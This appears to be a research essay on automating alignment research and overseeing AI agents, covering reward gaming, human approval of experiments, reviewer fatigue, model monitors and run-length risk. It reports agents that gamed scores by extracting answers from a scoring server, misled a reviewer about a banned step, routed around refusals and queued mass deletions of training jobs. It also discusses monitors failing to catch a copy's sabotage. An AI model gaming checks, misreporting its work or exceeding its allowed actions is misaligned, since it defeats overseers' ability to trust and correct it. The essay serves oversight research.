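Ten more studies of the same kind barely change the right-hand column, although they make the evidence look overwhelming in the company's estimate. One study that didn't rely on the assumption, with the same 55% pass rate, would cut the chance from 2.5% to about 1.4%. The size of the company's mistake depends on the invented 10% chance that the assumption is false. Even if that chance were only 1%, the company would be wrong by a factor of ten.

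Human research also has shared assumptions, and reviewers have blind spots in common. Agents add to the shared assumptions because copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and may have learned the same biases from the same training signal. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which. The paper suggests that these could help, but they only cover dependencies somebody has noticed. A company could instead base its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent picks them, the company has to trust the agent's judgment about which ones matter.

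The paper considers two ways to train agents to make these judgments well. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has without a way to check the harder tasks. Or they could use scalable oversight, which refers to methods that help people supervise work they couldn't assess unaided, often by splitting a hard question into easier ones. In a safety assessment, the answers to the easier questions are correlated probabilities, which existing methods can't combine well.

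### Nine agents working on one score

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 show what agents can do when people let them choose the methods. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave agents the problem of training a strong model well when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI models smarter than themselves. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, a strong model trained on correct answers gets 80%, and a strong model trained with only the teacher's help gets 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

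Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each from a different and deliberately vague starting point. They chose their own hypotheses, ran experiments in any order, shared findings on a forum and could send predictions to a scoring server without limit. The models they trained were small, so a training run took less than two hours. The agents reached a score of 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences after five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the study's researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, which had more working hours and could invent new methods.

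The methods only partly carried over to new cases. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, it produced a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect this was because they adapted the method quickly, but they also found that agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they are given.

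The agents gamed the measure in four ways, none of which the authors had predicted:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In code, agents worked out which groups of solutions came from the same model and how often each group was correct.
- Some agents tried many random starts, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.
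- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.
- On the coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to assess and read off whether it worked.

Anthropic's researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but when they patched the set-up, the agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on harder or unfamiliar questions didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, because some of them also worked on those questions in mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

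In early trials, agents also did better with no prescribed workflow than with a fixed sequence of steps. Agents that chose their own steps tended to try a small experiment before committing to a full one. A company that wants results therefore has a reason to let agents make more of the decisions. A little human direction still helped, because without assigned starting points the nine agents soon converged on a few ideas and made much less progress.

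### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment had tighter controls. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described agents' work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one problem at a time. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes on one processor.

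The score for each problem was a geometric mean across three to five public benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. That check would probably catch a method that made the model answer "I'm not sure" to everything, but it might miss one that made the model dodge only the questions designed to tempt it into lying.

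Agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw any result, so they could not invent a rationale afterwards. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model.

The best methods closed much of the gap to a perfect score on some problems and less on others, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and almost always appeared in Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

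For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas across seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, against 20% for the average human proposal. But the researchers never saw results or got to revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Agents that they gave a human idea to start from did no better than the rest.

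An AI monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step. Some attempts did more than one of these. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and may overlook the same problems. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

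Another test came closer to the Institute's scenario. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for Petri results, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

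### How much judgment the agents had

Both experiments gave agents wide freedom over methods and very little over the measure.

| Decision | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem to study | People | People |
| What counts as success | People | People |
| Which methods to try | Agents, from vague starting points | Agents |
| Which methods break the rules | People | An AI monitor applying people's rules |
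| What the results mean for safety | People | People |

The Institute's argument concerns work without a trustworthy score, so the successes don't refute it. Chen and colleagues cite the Institute's paper and call their own task comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix works. Anthropic likewise described the April problem as "unusually well-suited to automation".

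The gaming in the April experiment shows that agents find ways to raise a score without serving its purpose, including ways the score's designers had missed. The August results support the worry about shared errors, since 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique and 95% of those for power seeking relied on one family of training methods. A hidden defect in a technique shared this widely would affect hundreds of apparently separate attempts. However, people could check the agents' work fairly easily with data the agents had never seen. Where such data exist, a company can delegate the search for methods and keep much of its protection against flawed results.

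### Delegating empirical work first

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that companies can start with the work that is easiest to check and use it to make the rest checkable. In "number go up" research, people mainly check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they interpret experiments, and new experiments can prove their interpretations wrong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

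Much alignment research is normal science by this standard, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on the checking methods. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to predict its performance on problems they can't check.

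Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because someone has to fit varied evidence together. A flaw in a safety case is also more serious than a bug in capability research, which may waste a training run, because there may be no second chance to fix it. But Carlsmith doubts that companies need major conceptual advances before they can build agents as good as the best human alignment researchers. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, a co-author of the April study, expects a gradual transition that lets safeguards improve along with the models. According to Leike, Claude was already writing almost all of the research code and reading most of the transcripts. Some judgment had therefore already been delegated to the model, since reading transcripts partly depends on it.

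Carlsmith's disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is mostly about whether success on checkable problems predicts success on uncheckable ones. Both sides want experiments on this, and the Institute's list of future research includes tests much like Carlsmith's. But success in string theory would show only that an oversight method can recover answers experts already know. A safety assessment of a new kind of model has no known answers to check against, and the model may behave differently from every earlier one. Carlsmith's order of work still seems sensible because it produces evidence at each stage, but a company could follow it faithfully and reach the last stage without having tested the hardest judgment.

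*Automation collapse*, an earlier post linked to the Institute's safety cases team, explains why good test results alone don't show that a model is safe. Suppose an agent invents a training method and people approve it because the resulting models pass their tests. They still need an argument that passing those tests means a model is safe, just as they would if a person had invented the method. They could examine the agent's method and reasoning directly, but only if they can follow both. The April study's score of 0.97 applies to two small models, and anyone who treats it as evidence about supervising a model smarter than people has to defend that claim separately.

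The post therefore recommends asking whether a narrower set-up would do the same job. For example, a company could train one model only to rewrite inputs until another model behaves badly, instead of letting an agent design its own tests for hidden misbehaviour. People would then define most of the procedure in advance, and a weaker model, which is easier to contain, might be enough.

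## Human sign-off before experiments run

A company that lets an agent design its own experiments can still require a person to approve each one before it runs. The protection this gives depends on what the reviewer sees, how many requests arrive in a day, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

### What the reviewer sees

Companies can require sign-off on each action, each experiment or a whole plan, or only on spending above a limit.

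| What needs approval | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can catch | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One command or file edit | An obviously destructive command | Harmful code inside a script, or a badly designed experiment |
| Each experiment | The question, code, data and cost of one run | A flawed measure or an oversized job | Problems across runs, such as reporting the luckiest of 50 |
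| A whole plan | The goal, methods, budget and limits | An unwise goal or a loose limit | Anything the agent does within the limits |
| Spending above a limit | Only the expensive jobs | Wasted compute or an unexpected large training run | Cheap but harmful jobs |

Most commercial coding agents ask for approval of single commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), these prompts usually show a raw command on one line, while prompts for file edits and whole plans are the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The hypothetical study of deceptive answers would easily pass this kind of review, because its commands were harmless and only its grader was flawed.

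Before the agent uses any compute, a reviewer who sees the whole experiment could ask how the grader treats "I'm not sure". *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyses materials with an ion beam. Each study must pass two human go/no-go reviews, at different levels of detail. The agent proposes safety limits, a person approves them, and software enforces them during the run.

Approving a whole plan takes much less of the reviewer's time than approving each run. In the automated laboratory of *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a panel shows which samples the agent may use, along with its objective, budget and method. The reviewer approves the entire series with one click. Software then checks each run against the approved limits, and the agent doesn't ask again. A poor plan weakens this protection, and *The Agentic Researcher* warns that agents may pursue an unproductive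 direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail.

A company can require human approval only for experiments above a compute limit. Suppose the limit is 50 GPU-hours, and an agent launches 190 experiments of 5 GPU-hours each and 10 of 500 each. The reviewer checks 5% of the experiments, which account for 84% of the compute. But a 5-GPU-hour job can still delete a dataset, and an agent can avoid review by splitting a 500-GPU-hour job into 100 small ones unless the limit also applies to total compute.

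### Actions that nobody can undo

Reviewers can deal with many mistakes after an experiment runs. If an agent trains a bad model on isolated machines, the company loses some GPU-hours and someone deletes the model. But a review the next morning is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a dataset or posted confidential code on a public site.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents built on its models. Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, though it had limited context and the calls came from many kinds of work. If the same share held for an agent that launches 200 experiments a day, one or two a day would need approval in advance. A reviewer could spend half an hour on each and finish within an hour.

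Sorting the launches is harder, because the same command can be harmless in one place and destructive in another. For example, `git reset --hard` discards unsaved changes to code, which does nothing in a folder that has none but could erase a day's work in another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that looks at the state of the folder before allowing the command. People rarely get this information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. The company also has to decide who sorts the launches, since an agent that sorts its own could wrongly label an important one as reversible.

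In alignment research, a reversible experiment can lead to an irreversible decision. Preventing harm from the deceptive-answers experiment doesn't require advance approval, because a misleading chart does no damage until someone relies on it. A careful review after the run would be enough if it came before the team applied the training to a larger model.

### Two hundred launches a day

If an agent proposes *n* experiments, a share *p* of them are harmful, and the reviewer stops a share *c* of the harmful ones, then *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) harmful experiments go ahead. The reviewer's time limits *c*. At 6 minutes each, reviewing 200 experiments a day takes 20 hours, which is full-time work for two and a half people.

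Real agents already exceed this volume. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to work for two days on improving the training of a small language model, and it ran 700 experiments. Reviewing them at 6 minutes each would take 35 hours a day. VentureBeat reports that the agent completed 126 experiments in an earlier overnight run. Each had a fixed time limit, typically five minutes on one GPU, so reviewing an experiment would have taken longer than running it.

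Suppose 1% of launches are harmful and a careful 6-minute review stops 90% of those. With 20 launches a day, one person can review everything in two hours, and a harmful launch gets through about once every 50 days. With 200 launches a day, the same person can review only 80 in eight hours. If the other 120 run without review, *c*, the share of harmful launches stopped, falls from 90% to 36%.

| Launches a day | Reviewed carefully | Share of harmful launches stopped | Harmful launches that go ahead each day |
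|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 200 | 80, chosen at random | 36% | 1.28 |
| 200 | 80, including 80% of the harmful ones | 72% | 0.56 |

The number of launches rises tenfold between the first two rows, but the number of harmful ones that go ahead rises 64-fold. The 1% and 90% figures are invented, and a different catch rate would change the multiple. But as long as the reviewer's hours stay fixed, the harm grows faster than the number of launches. The last row shows that choosing well which launches to read helps a good deal.

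The reviewer could instead spend 2.4 minutes on each of the 200. That might work for small variations on a familiar experiment. For new experiments, the reviewer would probably have to read the agent's description and trust it.

### How approval becomes a formality

Research on automation complacency, the tendency to watch a usually reliable machine less closely, suggests that the 80th review will be less careful than the first, but the calculation assumes equal care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks and pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

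Reviewers also learn from experience to approve. If 1% of 200 launches are harmful, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them is right 198 times and may never hear about the other two. A reviewer who delays a good experiment probably hears about it the same day. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against reading repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, partly because of this kind of delivery pressure.

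The best measurement of this effect comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

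These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a researcher with credentials for a shared cluster. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most manual approval with an automated check. Still, the measured catch rate was only 5%, and the true rate would have to be ten times higher for frequent prompts to give much protection.

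People do better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. They had only 18 prompts to review, and each described the action plainly, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Refusals also varied widely by action. About 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport. A research agent's harmful launches could easily resemble the airport call, a small extra step that appears helpful.

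### What users of coding agents allow

Usage data show people moving away from approving each action. In its February 2026 study of millions of interactions, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

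Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users approving less and monitoring more. Monitoring is a reasonable way to supervise code, which people can test and revert, and it works for a training run that slowly goes wrong, but not for a deletion that finishes in two seconds.

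Anthropic reports that by August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so users weren't necessarily being careless. But 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any code.

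The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, and a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command. Still, the rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, which is one reason to ask for sign-off on plans.

People report more cautious habits in surveys. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* cites a May 2026 Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Someone who rarely or never does this can still approve nearly every action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed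 most or all of the agent's code.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited logs of their agents' actions, so many of them would find it hard to reconstruct an action they had approved without reading. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. The survey can't show whether inspecting changes made these developers more careful or whether they inspected changes because they were already careful.

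METR (2026) has data that might fill some of the gaps. Between February and April it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. It asked what permissions they give AI tools, how they review the work, and about cases where an AI took a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence. The report covers productivity and omits those answers because METR lacked the capacity to analyse them. The sample also has a serious selection problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while its own staff and contacts responded far more often.

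None of these sources measures how AI researchers approve experiments. Experiments are larger than shell commands and come up for approval less often, so reviewers may read them more carefully, but experiments are also harder to judge.

### A second model as reviewer

A company that can't provide 20 hours of human review a day can have another AI model approve experiments instead. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform for analysing brain scans that has a gate between planning and execution. A researcher approves plans in one mode, and an automated critic or supervisor with preset rules does so in another. The rules can cover scientific method as well as safety. In one example, the gate blocks an analysis that lacks a required record of how it divides the data for testing.

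In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check, which uses a model to review commands, blocked 89% of the dangerous ones, and its rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

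A model reviewer that is a copy of the agent may share the agent's errors, like the monitor in Chen and colleagues' experiment. It might also approve sabotage by its copy. A reviewer from another developer should share fewer errors with the agent, but companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods.

Adding a person to an automated check helps less than expected, because people and models can miss the same things. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands that looked harmless to the model also tended to look harmless to people.

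Yan tested a system in which a model screened the agent's actions and sent the doubtful ones to a person for approval. The screening cut the number of approval prompts from 18 to 10, and the model sent on all seven actions that nobody had requested. Participants then approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

An agent may still launch a harmful experiment after a reviewer blocks its first attempt. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* noticed that agents look for another route after a refusal, which is often what users want. If a reviewer stops 89% of harmful launches and the agent tries three variants, each with an independent 11% chance of approval, at least one gets through about 30% of the time. Claude Code limits the number of attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

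The 89% applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. Nobody has published a comparable figure for experiments that are harmful because they are badly designed, and a model reviewer would probably catch far fewer of those.

### When the delay is worth it

One view is that sign-off mainly slows research down. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and the low catch rates support this for routine commands. The delay matters most for short experiments. If a reviewer takes half an hour to respond, a five-minute experiment takes 35 minutes, and an agent that runs one experiment at a time completes a seventh as many. It runs none overnight if no one is there to approve them. For a two-day training run, the same half hour adds about 1%.

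The other view is that sign-off is the last chance to prevent harm, which is true of some launches. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check before execution prevented the loss, and a review the next day would have been too late. The case is therefore stronger evidence for checking dangerous actions in advance than for having a person do the checking. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

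Whether a person should approve each experiment before it runs depends on the experiment. Large or irreversible experiments are rare enough for a person to review each request properly, and waiting for approval adds little time to a long run. Short experiments on isolated machines are numerous and mostly harmless, so approving the overall plan and reviewing the results should catch more problems than hurriedly approving 200 separate requests. The choice is harder for small experiments that affect shared systems, where it may be better to remove the agent's access to those systems than to rely on someone noticing the harmful request.

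Some proposals would require human approval before an AI system improves itself or another system, but the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear, as Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. Measuring reviewers' catch rate would be a useful start. A company could slip harmless imitations of dangerous experiments into its reviewers' queue, much as Anthropic's vendor did with commands, and count how many they stop. Twenty imitations would give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who stopped 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. That would still be enough to distinguish a reviewer who stops 90% from one who stops 5%.

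## Run length between human checks

After a company approves an agent's plan, or stops requiring approval, the agent may work for hours or weeks before a person checks on it again. A longer run gives the agent more chances to do harm, but it also gives people and monitoring software more time to notice a problem.

### How risk grows over a run

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance, in any hour of work, of doing something harmful such as deleting another team's dataset. Its chance of completing an 8-hour run without doing harm is 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. For a two-week run of 336 hours, that chance is 0.999³³⁶, or 71.5%. The chance of at least one harmful act is therefore about 0.8% for the short run and 28.5% for the long one.

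The 1 in 1,000 is a hazard rate *h*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it hasn't happened yet. If *h* stays constant, the chance of at least one harmful act in time *T* is 1 − exp(−*hT*). When *hT* is small, this is close to *hT*, so doubling the length of a short run roughly doubles the risk.

In this formula, risk depends only on the total number of hours. Forty-two separate 8-hour runs carry the same 28.5% risk as one two-week run, so shorter runs help only if the checks between them are useful.

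The rate in this example is invented, and a real one would be hard to measure. At this rate, a company would need about 10,000 hours of agent work to see ten such acts, and its reviewers would have to catch every one.

### When the hazard isn't constant

The hazard may rise during a run if an agent tries riskier workarounds after several failures. It may fall if most of the traps in a new environment show up on the first day. The Weibull distribution is a common way to model these changes. It gives the chance of harm by time *T* as 1 − exp(−(*T*/*b*)^*k*). The hazard falls over time if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The constant *b* sets the overall level of risk.

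Errors can also share a cause. Suppose the agent misreads its starting instruction in one run out of ten. That run has a hazard of 0.01 per hour, and the other nine have a hazard of zero. The average hazard at the start is still 0.001 per hour.

| How the hazard behaves | Chance of harm in 8 hours | Chance of harm in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.8% | 28.5% |
| Falls during the run (*k* = 0.7) | 0.8% | 10% |
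| Rises during the run (*k* = 1.3) | 0.8% | 64% |
| One run in ten is dangerous | 0.8% | 10% |

A company that tested its agent only on 8-hour runs would see the same result in all four cases, so it could not tell whether a two-week run carries a 10% risk or a 64% risk. The 10% risk in the last row is also worse than it looks, because each dangerous run contains more than three harmful acts on average, and if ten agents receive the same misleading instruction, all ten will probably go wrong in the same two weeks.

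Agents sometimes correct themselves, which lowers the risk. If an agent notices and repairs 60% of its harmful acts before they matter, the effective hazard falls to 0.0004 and the two-week risk to 12.6%. But an agent can only repair reversible harm, and it won't repair harm it caused on purpose.

### Detection before harm

Now suppose that a person or a monitor may notice trouble and stop the run, at a constant rate *d*. Harm comes first only if neither event has happened yet. The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is exp(−(*h* + *d*)*t*), and multiplying this by *h* and adding it up over the whole run gives

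*h*/(*h* + *d*) × (1 − exp(−(*h* + *d*)*T*)).

If *d* is 0.004 per hour, four times the hazard, the two-week risk falls from 28.5% to about 16%. The risk would never exceed 20% however long the run lasted, whereas without detection harm would eventually be certain. Detection barely changes the risk of an 8-hour run, which stays at about 0.8%, because there is little time to notice anything.

The formula doesn't show how much work is lost to early stops. People stop about 65% of the two-week runs early, and only 19% finish without a stop or a harmful act. The average run does 163 of its 336 hours of work, and the risk for each hour worked is still 1 in 1,000. If the company restarts every stopped run until all 336 hours are done, the risk goes back up to 28.5%. Detection therefore makes a given amount of research safer only if it picks out runs that are more dangerous than average, or if people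 fix the cause of the stop before restarting.

The formula also covers only detection before the first harmful act. Detection afterwards can still limit the damage, and Anthropic's formal risk model relies on this. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarizes Anthropic's argument that a model attempting harm repeatedly would probably be caught at least once. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the misses are unrelated, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. That is good protection against a slow campaign of small sabotage, but not against a single irreversible act.

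### What regular checks change

If harmful acts come without warning, a daily check can't prevent the first one, but it shortens the time before anyone finds out to about 12 hours on average, assuming the check never misses. Faster detection matters a lot when an agent has corrupted a dataset, because every later experiment that uses the data will be wrong too, but it hardly matters when the agent has deleted a dataset with no backup.

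Regular checks do much better if trouble builds up in stages. Suppose an agent starts out harmless but may come to treat old files on a shared disk as free space. It picks up this habit at a rate of 0.002 per hour, and from then on deletes something important at a rate of 0.005 per hour. Each check finds and corrects the habit if it's there.

| Checks during a two-week run | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
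| None | 27% |
| One, after a week | 18% |
| Daily | 3.7% |
| Every 8 hours | 1.3% |

With no checks, this agent is about as dangerous as the one with a constant hazard. Daily checks cut the risk by a factor of seven because the agent rarely has time to pick up the habit and act on it within one day. If each daily check finds the habit only half the time, the risk is about 9%, still a third of the risk without checks. But more frequent checks take more of the reviewers' time, and reviewers in a hurry catch less.

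How much regular checks help therefore depends on whether agents go wrong gradually and whether the early signs are visible to whoever is checking.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known statistic about AI agents and long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the common misreading that the time horizon is how long an agent can work alone.

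An agent with a 40-hour horizon may need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 40 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

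Horizons have grown quickly. In early March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months before Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

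The individual values are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they would take humans instead of measuring it. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

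Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in METR's statistical model lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

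METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear instructions and results that software can usually score. The November update included some work that requires judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

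Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be a poor measure of safety, because it counts successes and failures and ignores what else the agent does. An agent may fail harmlessly by stopping and reporting that it is stuck, or succeed after killing a colleague's training job to free up processors. METR looks for reward hacking and rescores the affected runs, but its tasks take place in test environments where there is little to damage. A longer horizon may even increase exposure to harm, because companies give longer runs to agents that can finish longer tasks.

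### The half-life model and its replies

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed an explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. METR's earlier data fit a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute, as an unstable atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

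Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* makes clear that these minutes are human working time, not the agent's own time. The pattern may arise because a long task consists of many steps, failure at any of which could end the attempt.

Hamilton (2026) finds a constant hazard implausible because a two-day task probably differs in kind from a two-hour one. Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull distribution and found that the hazard falls as tasks get longer. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model based on this work, gives the shape parameter *k* as roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best AI models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

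For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the two models predict rather different success rates.

| Task length in human hours | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 77% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 6% | 16% |

The gap is largest at high reliability. This agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 35 minutes with a constant hazard, but only up to about 6 minutes with the falling hazard. A company that wants near-certain success should therefore expect to assign much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests.

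If an agent's failure rate falls as it runs, that could be a reason to avoid frequent checks. *On economics of ASI agents* argues that splitting a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. If so, a check that replaces the agent or erases its record of the work could do more harm than good, though a check that only reads the logs would not.

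The data compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when in a run an agent goes wrong, so they don't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. GPT-5's results suggest another explanation. If an agent can always do some tasks and never do others, runs on the impossible tasks fail early and the remaining runs look increasingly reliable, even though no single run has become more reliable. A newly started agent would then do just as well on one of the easy tasks as an agent that had been running for a while.

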